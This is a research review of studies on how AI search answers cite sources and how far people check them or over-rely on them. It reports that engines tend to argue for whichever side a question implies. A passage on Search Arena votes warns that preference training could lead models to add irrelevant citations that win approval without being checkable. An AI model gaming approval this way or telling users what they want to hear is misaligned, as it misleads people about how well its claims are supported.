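Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the verdicts, 20 from each row of the table, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the AI had judged the claim too leniently. The annotators found no errors in the three failing rows, but they checked only 20 verdicts from each, so as many as 15% of the verdicts in a row could still be wrong.

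Support also varied by subject and was highest for health (94.8% of claims) and politics (93.7%), where mistakes can do the most harm. Xu and colleagues report that support was largely unrelated to the quality of the cited sites, so choosing better sites wouldn't by itself make the summaries more faithful to their sources.

The contradicted claims are the most worrying, because Google's summary cited a page that contradicts it. Opening the right page can reveal the contradiction, but Xu and colleagues point out that someone who reads only the summary can't detect it.

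### Whether the cited pages are any good

Xu and colleagues rated sources with a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of ordinary results. But the first three ordinary links scored slightly higher than the cited pages for the same searches (0.75 compared with 0.74). A user who skips the overview and opens one of the top results will therefore find a source that is, on average, at least as credible. This comparison covers only sites that have a score, and about 40% of the cited pages had none.

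*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* rated 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave when answering the same 30 questions in July 2025. One of the two researchers scored each reference from 1 to 4 on five qualities, and the two then agreed on the final scores. For accuracy, ChatGPT averaged 3.25, Claude 3.23 and Gemini 3.19. Alibaba's Qwen came last with 2.27.

"Accuracy" here means how factually correct the cited source seemed to the researchers, not whether it supported the chatbot's sentence. They gave the lowest score to references that didn't exist or wouldn't open. Converting ChatGPT's 3.25 out of 4 to 81% would not make it comparable with the 74.5% from 2023, because the first is an average rating of sources and the second is the share of citations that passed a test. The models are also out of date, with ChatGPT, for example, running GPT-4o.

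The number of references a chatbot gives is a poor guide to how carefully it chose them. Claude gave exactly ten references for every question, and the researchers suspect this was a fixed setting. DeepSeek averaged about two.

### Citations to pages written by AI

Some of the cited pages were themselves written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 3,056 of these as AI-written, or about 16%.

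Each page counts once in this share, no matter how many answers it appeared in. By the researchers' figures, 27.8% of the pages that Copilot cited were AI-generated, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The total depends on a single detector, Pangram, which correctly classified all 200 human texts and 200 AI texts in a test set. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, assuming AI wrote all of them. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore regard 16% as a lower bound. However, the flagged pages included some from a US government archive of medical research, and the researchers couldn't confirm how the pages were written. They checked 200 flagged pages for a notice that AI had been involved and found none.

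An AI-written page can be accurate, and it can support a claim as well as any other page. But a citation should give the reader a reason to believe the claim beyond the chatbot's word for it, and opening the link adds little if another language model wrote the page and no one checked the facts. One site with 28 flagged pages, factually.co, is described on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool," with the caveat that "Accuracy is hard." A reader who opened a cited page there would find text that matched the answer and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that a person had confirmed it.

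### When experts checked answers in their own fields

Automated audits can process thousands of answers, but they don't show how a citation looks to someone who knows the subject. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (*Search Engines in the AI Era*, 2025) watched 21 people with technical expertise, many of them doctoral students, use Google and an AI search engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). In the first half of each session, participants asked questions from their own fields and thought aloud as they read the results.

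All 21 participants found citations that didn't support the text. Sometimes the statement was correct but wasn't in the cited source, which an expert can recognise but a beginner can't. Eighteen participants complained about claims with no citation. Twelve noticed that differently numbered sources contained the same material, which made an answer look better supported than it was. Perplexity showed five sources for every answer but cited only 2.6 of them on average.

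Fourteen participants felt that checking the answers was more work than an ordinary search. One called comparing the answer with the website "an additional step which no one wants to do." Another said, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

The second half of the session used debate topics. The researchers asked participants for their opinions, then gave them questions that leaned towards or against them. Someone who approved of zoos, for example, might have to search for "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" The table shows how many sources participants hovered over and clicked per search.

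| | Sources hovered over | Sources clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Perplexity | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Bing Copilot | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| YouChat | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| AI search, question leaned towards the participant's view | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| AI search, question leaned against it | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The gap in clicks between Google and the AI engines is an imperfect measure of how often people check sources. The AI engines displayed only about four sources per answer, so there was less to click. On Google, people usually have to open a page to get an answer, so most of those clicks weren't made to check a claim.

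The last two rows are more informative because the participants were using the same kind of product. They clicked more than three times as many sources when the question went against their opinion. Nineteen of the 21 participants noticed that the engines tended to argue for whichever side the question implied. So someone who phrases a question to match what they already believe will tend to get an answer that agrees with them, and will be less likely to open its sources. But the study was small, and its statistical tests appear to treat searches by the same person as independent, which overstates how certain the difference is.

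Sixteen participants also found the answers too confident. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar by counting tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", in answers to 11,000 real Google queries. These words made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web first, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews.

The paper's summary describes confident language as unchanged, but in its own averages, words expressing certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and to 0.5% in the overviews. The answers seem to have become more neutral rather than more confident. Some of the hedging may also have become unnecessary once the model had sources. Still, readers who use words like "perhaps" to decide what to check will find fewer of them.

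### How often people open the sources

The experts knew that researchers were watching them, and the researchers had encouraged them to follow links. The main evidence on everyday use is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used software to record the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches, 12,593 in all, produced an AI Overview.

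| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the overview | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is a share of visits to a results page. It doesn't mean that 1% of people ever click a source, or that people open 1% of the links they see.

Pew Research Center inferred clicks from the next address each person visited. If it matched one of the first three sources in the overview, Pew counted the visit as a click on a source, even if the person had used the same link in the ordinary results. This could make the figure too high, but leaving out clicks on later sources could make it too low. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some people may never have seen the overview recorded for their search. Clicks on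 sources would probably still be rare if these problems were corrected.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, report the same 1%, but they analysed the same people in the same month, so this isn't independent confirmation. They add a statistical model that accounts for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the search. After these adjustments, the odds that someone clicked an ordinary result were still roughly half as high when an overview was present. The data can't show that the overview was the cause, but a randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

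Chapekis and colleagues also report that, on a computer, Google highlighted up to three sources beside the overview. On a phone, it might show none until the user tapped "Show more", which adds a step before the user can start checking.

People click citations more often in the laboratory. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates also judged the accuracy of answers from the nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

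The paper doesn't make clear whether these rates are shares of references or of answers. If the students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, much like the experts, because ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer. If they clicked something in 12% of the answers, they opened no references for the rest. Either way, comparing the 12% with Pew's 1% doesn't show that ChatGPT users are more careful than Google users, because the students were told to assess accuracy, while the people in Pew's data were simply using the web.

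### What a low click rate doesn't show

Around two-thirds of all searches in Pew's data, with or without an overview, ended without a click on any result on the page, so the 1% does not show that people believe whatever the overview states. People often use a search page for a quick look, and there are several good reasons not to open a source.

Users may already know the answer and want only a reminder, or may recognise the right answer when they see it. They may know the source by name, such as a national weather service, and trust it without reading the page. They may also compare the overview with the short extracts under the ordinary results, which the browsing data would not show. Some will check later or elsewhere, for instance by asking a pharmacist.

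Often the question isn't important enough to justify opening a citation. Sports searches produced more than a third of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected. In the cost-benefit example from the second section, a user's time was worth $36 an hour and a check caught 80% of errors. Suppose also that 2.7% of claims are wrong, the share that a cited page contradicted, and that opening a page and finding the relevant passage takes a minute. Checking a claim is then worthwhile only if believing a wrong one would cost the user more than about $28. A mistake about a kick-off time would rarely cost that much, but a mistake about the dose of a medicine easily could. If the overview displayed the passage and the check took five seconds, the threshold would drop to about $2.30.

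Clicks are also an imperfect sign of checking, because a person may open a source to read more about the subject without comparing it with the summary. The browsing data can't measure overreliance, because it doesn't record which answers were wrong or whether people believed them. The citation audits can't measure it either, because they didn't observe any users.

If people open a source in only 1% of visits, the cited pages can directly correct very few mistaken beliefs. In the other visits, a citation can affect trust only through what is visible on the screen, such as the name of the site or the number of links.

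### Preferring answers with more citations

Users seem to favour answers that display more sources. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked a question, received two answers from anonymous AI models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. In seven weeks of spring 2025, the site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and predicts the winner from the difference between the two scores. They added features of the answers, such as length, to see which are associated with winning. The table's last column converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer with one more unit of the feature wins an otherwise even contest. The units are standardised, so one unit is not one word or one citation.

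| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. If voters had read the cited pages and cared about what they found, the association should have been much weaker for irrelevant citations.

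Miroyan and colleagues state explicitly that these correlations don't establish a cause. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have liked them for that reason. The last two rows come from only about 800 conversations, in which an AI judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The votes also don't measure accuracy. Only about a fifth of the requests were simple factual questions. When three experts judged 100 of the contests, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

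Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media tended to do slightly better with voters, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad for the question, or too old for news. In one example, the voter chose an answer to a sports question that cited a news outlet's more recent coverage over one that cited Wikipedia.

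Even if the number of citations doesn't itself cause users to vote for an answer, the pattern is a problem for companies that train their models on user preferences. A reward model trained on these votes could raise an answer's score for an irrelevant link almost as readily as for a useful one. Unless the company also checked the linked pages, training could lead the model to add citations that make its answers more popular but no easier to verify.

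## An experiment with sources and explanations on right and wrong answers

A controlled experiment can measure overreliance directly, unlike the audits and browsing records in the last section. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The links reduced overreliance, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers.

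### Eight questions and an invented AI

The researchers attributed the answers to a fictional AI system called Theta, but generated the text with ChatGPT and took the links from Perplexity. Each question had two possible answers. For example, one question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do).

Each participant answered eight questions and saw every combination once: a right or a wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. An explanation was a paragraph of supporting details in the AI's own words. The sources were three links to whole web pages rather than to particular passages.

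Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. The instructions included a warning that Theta could be wrong but didn't give its error rate. Participants never learned whether their own answers were correct.

The questions came from two National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts. In a pilot study, 50 people answered 32 candidate questions without help, and the researchers kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Most people guess wrong on such questions, so Theta's wrong answers tended to confirm what participants already thought.

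### Ten points less overreliance

The first three rows of the table show percentages of answers. The third, calculated from the first two, is the share of all decisions that were correct.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
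| Correct decisions | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Minutes spent when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Sources alone lowered overreliance by 10 percentage points compared with a bare answer, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 17 points. Participants also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they weren't just distrusting everything. That increase could be due to chance, but sources clearly affected right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002).

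Even with sources, participants accepted 68% of wrong answers. They also felt more confident when wrong answers came with sources than when they came alone.

Explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a paragraph arguing for an answer usually gives the reader no way to check it. When answers had both an explanation and sources, as chatbot answers often do, participants accepted 76.9% of the wrong ones, nearly the same share as when answers had neither.

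Without sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The choice of questions probably explains this, since many participants who agreed with Theta may have been following their own guess. Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants for their own answers before showing Theta's, so they can't tell how many did this. The comparisons between the columns are still fair, because the researchers assigned the formats to questions at random.

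No format led to much better decisions than a coin toss (50%). Sources alone did best in this experiment, but that depends on Theta being wrong half the time, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is far worse than real systems. If the AI were right 90% of the time and participants accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would make correct decisions about 74% of the time with both explanations and sources and 69% with sources alone, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. The combination does better than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, because the additional right answers people accept then outnumber the additional wrong ones.

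The acceptance rates might change with a more accurate AI. People would have less reason to check its answers, so sources might reduce overreliance less than they did here.

### Most participants never opened a link

Each participant saw four answers with sources. The researchers tracked whether they opened at least one link for each.

| Answers for which the participant opened a link | Participants |
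|---|---|
| None | 189 |
| One | 33 |
| Two | 18 |
| Three | 23 |
| All four | 45 |

Participants opened a link for 25.8% of the answers that included links. That is low for a task where the goal was to answer correctly, though far above the 1% of visits in Pew's data on everyday Google use. More than 60% of participants never opened a link, and the 45 who checked every time account for over half of the checked answers. Participants checked slightly less often when the answer also had an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

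People check much more when someone is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. They opened sources in 30 of the 47 cases (64%) where ChatGPT supplied them. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant believed its answer until a source revealed the mistake.

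In the main experiment, participants who opened a link did better when Theta was wrong.

| When Theta was wrong | Participant gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| Sources shown, participant opened at least one | 37.0% |
| Sources shown, participant opened none | 24.2% |
| No sources shown | 19.5% |

Accuracy was 13 points higher when participants opened a link, but they chose whether to open one, so the link itself may not have caused the difference. Those who opened one may have been more careful or more interested in the question, and might have done better anyway. Some may have opened a link because they already doubted the answer, and that doubt could explain why they rejected it.

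Participants' ratings suggest that doubt was part of why they opened links. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link rated Theta's justification at 4.08 out of 7, compared with 4.87 for those who didn't. But they may also have lowered their rating after reading the page, and the data can't show whether the doubt or the click came first.

The bias could also run the other way. People who already knew the right answer had no need to open a link, which would raise the accuracy of the group that didn't open one. The true effect of opening a link could therefore be smaller or larger than 13 points.

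The effect of showing links is easier to establish because the researchers assigned them at random. On average, links raised people's accuracy when Theta was wrong from 19.5% to about 27.4%. Some of this benefit may have gone to people who never opened a link, because the web addresses were visible and could contain evidence. When Theta wrongly answered that the eye does not have more than a million moving parts, one address below its answer included "over-2-million-working-parts".

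### Why opening a link often wasn't enough

Participants who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, so fake or broken sources can't explain why participants accepted those answers.

A page can be accurate and relevant without containing the fact that refutes the answer. The researchers found sources for a wrong answer by asking Perplexity why it was correct, and that wording probably influenced which pages it returned. For the false claim that human brains are bigger than they were 100,000 years ago, one link led to a Britannica section titled "Increasing brain size". The right answer to the same question came with a BBC article about why brains used to be bigger.

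Some questions also required two facts. More people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than to the surface of the Moon, but Theta's wrong answer was the Moon. Two of its three links led to pages about people who had walked on the Moon, and the third led to an article about what explorers have found in the trench. The right answer linked to Wikipedia's list of everyone who has reached the bottom. A participant who opened the links below the wrong answer could easily confirm the number of moonwalkers without learning how many people had reached the bottom of the trench.

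The links also led to whole pages, so participants had to find the relevant passage themselves. Those who opened a link spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question, about a minute longer than those who didn't. That leaves little time to read even one long article, and participants received a flat $3.75 for the whole study. These links resemble the written directions in the maze experiments more than the highlighted route. Kim and colleagues didn't test cited spans, which would have removed most of this searching.

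Finally, a few questions had debatable answers. The book's claim about the eye depends on what counts as a moving part, and even the explanation for the "right" answer included the caveat that many of the components might not qualify. A participant who read a page on the anatomy of the eye and agreed with Theta would have counted as overreliant, but may have read the source correctly.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

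Sometimes a reader can catch an error without leaving the answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

| Theta's wrong answer | What its explanation also stated |
|---|---|
| More than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil | Brazil has about 213 million people, and South America about 430 million |
| Skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs | Skin is about 64% water, and the lungs about 83% |
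| The platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young | Echidnas lay eggs |

Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. A contradiction is somewhat like a route that crosses a wall in the maze experiments, because everything needed to detect the error is on the screen.

But most participants still accepted the contradictory answers and rated their justification fairly highly, at 5.13 out of 7. The contradictions took some effort to notice. In the Brazil example, readers have to divide one number by another, and the explanation about skin includes a higher figure for the lungs but discounts it because of their "tissue composition". A reader who skims for the conclusion will see precise figures and a confident tone.

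The contradictions also didn't reduce overreliance much below its level without any explanation. Based on the earlier table, participants accepted an average of about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation. So the contradictions mainly cancelled the extra trust that a consistent explanation would have created.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources, because Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in text ChatGPT generated rather than assigning them at random. All the contradictory answers belonged to just three questions, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons. A stronger test would show some people the original explanation and others a version with the contradiction removed.

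None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this small set a contradiction always meant that the answer was wrong. But nine of the 12 wrong answers also had consistent explanations, so a reader who rejected every contradictory answer and accepted the rest would still have accepted those nine. Readers will have this cue less often if newer models produce fewer contradictions but still make mistakes.

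Contradictions can also appear between answers. In the think-aloud study, ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla's first car came out, then changed it to 2006. The participant noticed, questioned ChatGPT for three more rounds and reached the right answer. Asking again takes little effort and needs no source, but a model can repeat the same mistake each time.

### Trust in irrelevant citations

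Kim and colleagues used only relevant sources, and they warn that bad ones could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how people react to citations unrelated to the answer.

In March 2024, 303 online participants each typed in ten of their own questions. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numbers. Depending on the participant, the citations linked either to pages that Google had returned for the answer or to pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

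Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Five citations didn't increase trust significantly more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so at least some of them noticed the difference.

The paper's abstract reports that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is less direct than it sounds. The main analysis estimates a positive effect of having any citation and a negative effect of the citation being random. A random citation increases trust compared with no citation only if the positive effect is larger, and the paper doesn't report a separate test of that.

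The paper does compare trust in answers whose random citations participants checked with trust in answers that had no citations. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to reveal the page's address, which takes only a second. Participants checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. The average trust rating was 7.55 for answers with checked random citations and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that an irrelevant citation no longer increases trust once the reader sees where it leads.

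Checking was also associated with lower trust overall. Ding and colleagues interpret this through a theory that people monitor those they don't trust, which would mean that low trust causes checking. But an address that looks irrelevant could also lower trust, and the researchers can't separate the two explanations, for the same reason that Kim and colleagues can't isolate the effect of opening a link.

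Participants asked their own questions, so the researchers had no answer key and could measure trust but not overreliance. A person can trust an answer more and still reject it, and the PaperTrail study found that lower trust didn't lead people to edit more. Still, the results of the two experiments are consistent. Citations made people more comfortable with an answer whether or not they looked at the citations, and most people didn't look.

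### When people can search for themselves

Kim and colleagues banned outside searches, which made their experiment easier to control but less realistic, since ordinary users can open another tab. Participants who doubted an answer without links had no way to check it, and one wrote, "my gut was my best answer".

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. The answers came with links, and participants could also ask the chatbot more questions, click a button to open a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

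The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The intended answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many sources credit Asian elephants because of a more famous 2006 study. The chatbot's wrong answers were all common mistakes of this kind.

About 72% of participants checked answers by visiting at least one page outside the chatbot, and only 13% used no source and asked the chatbot no further questions. But people who generally trusted chatbots were more likely to accept its wrong answers. They were also less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which is a weak check if the same system made the mistake.

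Overreliance therefore persisted when people could search freely. But every participant had access to web search, so the study can't show how much search reduced overreliance. Its agreement rates also aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures, because its questions had four options instead of two.

Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited were pages the chatbot had linked to. People who wanted to check an answer ran their own search, perhaps because the search button was convenient or because they wanted evidence that the chatbot hadn't selected. Improving the links will do little for people who check answers this way.

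Participants also seemed to check out of habit more than in response to particular answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. In both this study and Kim and colleagues', about three-quarters of participants either always checked or never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to who checked.

Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot agreed with it much less often. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones, so their scepticism shifted mistakes from overreliance to underreliance more than it helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

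Participants also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it added friendly phrases and emojis to the same information, as it did for half of them. The published estimates imply that an otherwise average participant would accept a wrong answer roughly 35% of the time from the neutral chatbot and 53% from the friendly one, but the margins of error are wide. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they had decided whom to believe.

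### A second AI or an ordinary web page

Yazan and colleagues report that visiting other AI sources predicted accuracy, while visiting ordinary web pages didn't. AI sources included other chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. In the table, a positive estimate means participants who visited more of these sources were more often right. As with the mazes, the estimates aren't percentage points.

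| | AI sources | Ordinary web pages |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.20 (p = 0.008) | −0.03 (p = 0.663) |
| Chatbot was right | 0.53 (p = 0.019) | −0.14 (p = 0.430) |
| Chatbot was wrong | 0.11 (p = 0.329) | 0.08 (p = 0.585) |

The association between AI sources and accuracy comes mainly from the cases where the chatbot was right. A second AI that gives the same answer may reassure someone who would otherwise have rejected a correct answer, which would reduce underreliance. When the chatbot was wrong, neither kind of source clearly predicted accuracy, so the study doesn't show that a second AI protects people from overreliance.

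The researchers also asked whether the association came from differences between people or from what each person did on a given question. People who consulted more AI sources overall were more accurate (estimate 0.29, p < 0.001), but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual (0.00, p = 0.978). If the second opinion were helping, people would probably do better on the questions where they sought it. Perhaps people who use several AI tools are more diligent or better at judging answers. People may also have sought extra opinions on the hardest questions, which would hide a real benefit.

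Yazan and colleagues nevertheless suggest consulting another AI to counter misplaced reliance, since it can search and combine several pages with little effort from the user. Their data only weakly support this. The extension recorded which sites people visited but not what they read there, so the study can't show how often the second AI gave the right answer or repeated the chatbot's mistake. The researchers had also chosen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, which makes shared mistakes more likely than usual.

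The result for web pages doesn't show that ordinary search is useless, either. The researchers had taken the wrong options from misleading search results, so a participant who opened several pages could easily find support for the wrong answer. The measure also counts pages regardless of quality, so someone who opened six articles about elephants would score higher than someone who went straight to the 2001 dolphin study, by six to one.

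## Showing evidence without the AI's verdict

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another AI to check it. The second AI usually returns evidence copied from sources, a verdict on whether the answer is true, and an explanation supporting the verdict. All of these could help a person catch a mistake, but a wrong verdict could also lead them to abandon a correct judgment. Several experiments have therefore tested whether people do better when they see only the evidence and have to reach their own verdict.

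### Passages and explanations in 2023

In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online participants to judge whether claims were true, 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool whoever checked them, and half were false. One group got no help, another got ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third group got a verdict and explanation from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows how often each group judged correctly.

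| | No help | Ten passages | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI judged correctly | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims the AI judged wrongly | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |

Only the third group saw the AI's verdicts. The first two rows group everyone's answers by whether the AI was right, so the three groups can be compared on the same claims.

Overall, passages and explanations seemed equally good, and people spent only 1.0 minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with passages. But when the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted its verdict 65% of the time, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This harm nearly cancelled out the benefit of explanations when the AI was right, which was on about 78% of the claims. Anyone who had copied the AI's verdicts would have scored 78%, better than any of the three groups.

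Two other groups tried possible remedies. One saw the AI argue both for and against each claim, and the other saw the explanation together with the passages. Both relied less on wrong explanations, but neither was more accurate than the group that saw only the passages.

### An AI fact-checker in five steps

The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check single sentences, such as one about strawberries as a source of vitamin C.

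1. The model splits the sentence into claims. Here, they are that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily intake.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim, and repeats this until it has enough.
3. It selects the most relevant quotes. One page puts an adult's daily requirement at 40 mg, and another gives 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries.
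4. It writes a short explanation and a verdict for each claim.
5. It gives an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is accurate.

Software confirms that each quote matches the web text word for word.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the final one and the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. For example, if the model judged a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. Verdicts with higher confidence were generally more accurate.

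The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating counted as the truth. The AI matched that rating 87.7% of the time, while ordinary online participants working without the AI matched it 75.1% of the time.

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 of the sentences. Its accuracy on these was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because people could improve on the AI's judgments, and because they wanted to know whether an assistant that was less accurate than its users could still help them.

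Overreliance has a slightly different meaning here, because two AI outputs are involved. The participants, or raters, checked a sentence from Google's chatbot with help from the fact-checking model. If the fact-checker labels a true sentence inaccurate and the rater agrees, the rater has relied too much on the fact-checker, even though they rejected what the chatbot wrote. Raters who see only evidence have no verdict to accept, so Jain and colleagues counted a display as causing overreliance if raters who used it did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong.

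### Ten ways to present the same check

The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people each, and nobody took part in more than one. All participants could search the web themselves.

One group worked without the AI. Another saw only its search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotes. Six more saw different combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two full outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it wasn't. Every display carried a warning that the AI's information could be misleading.

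The table shows the accuracy of three groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

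(The 71.3% in the table happens to equal the accuracy of the majority vote mentioned above, but it measures something else: individual ratings on the sentences the AI got right.)

Showing evidence alone raised raters' accuracy by eight points where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, raters did much worse than those without help. The AI was right on 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on 111. The fuller display led to about 25 more correct ratings than no help on the sentences the AI got right and 18 fewer on those it got wrong, a net gain of seven, compared with about 16 for evidence alone.

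The harm from the fuller display is statistically well established (p < 0.001), but the overall benefit of evidence is less certain (p = 0.023). That benefit came from one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be nearly one in five. The evidence group did significantly better than only two of the other assisted groups, and the group with the fuller display wasn't one of them.

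In the other groups, a verdict by itself had no clear effect on how people did on the sentences the AI got wrong. People did significantly worse on those sentences when the verdict came with a confidence score, or with reasoning and quotes. Perhaps the added justification made the verdict seem more trustworthy and harder to ignore.

Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference (68.7% overall). Raters who saw the debate scored lowest, at 64.9%, though not significantly below the unaided group. The debate avoided overreliance but didn't help them when the AI was right. It was about twice as long as the next longest display, so many raters may have stopped reading it.

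Raters took longer with every form of help than without it, especially when they saw evidence. The researchers suggest that evidence led people to visit the linked pages more often. In this experiment, evidence seems to have improved accuracy by getting people to check more rather than by making each check quicker.

Extra pay had less effect here than in the maze experiments, where a higher reward reduced overreliance. In additional groups, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right. This didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

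### Dividing the work between people and the AI

People with evidence were still less accurate than the AI across all the sentences. But the AI made many of its errors where its confidence was low, so the researchers used the AI's verdict for the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62% and a majority vote of people for the other 280.

The AI alone was 87.7% accurate on all 1,918 sentences. Combining it with unaided people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and combining it with people who saw evidence raised it to 91.3%. Errors fell from about 236 with the AI alone to 205 with unaided people and 167 with people who saw evidence. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance.

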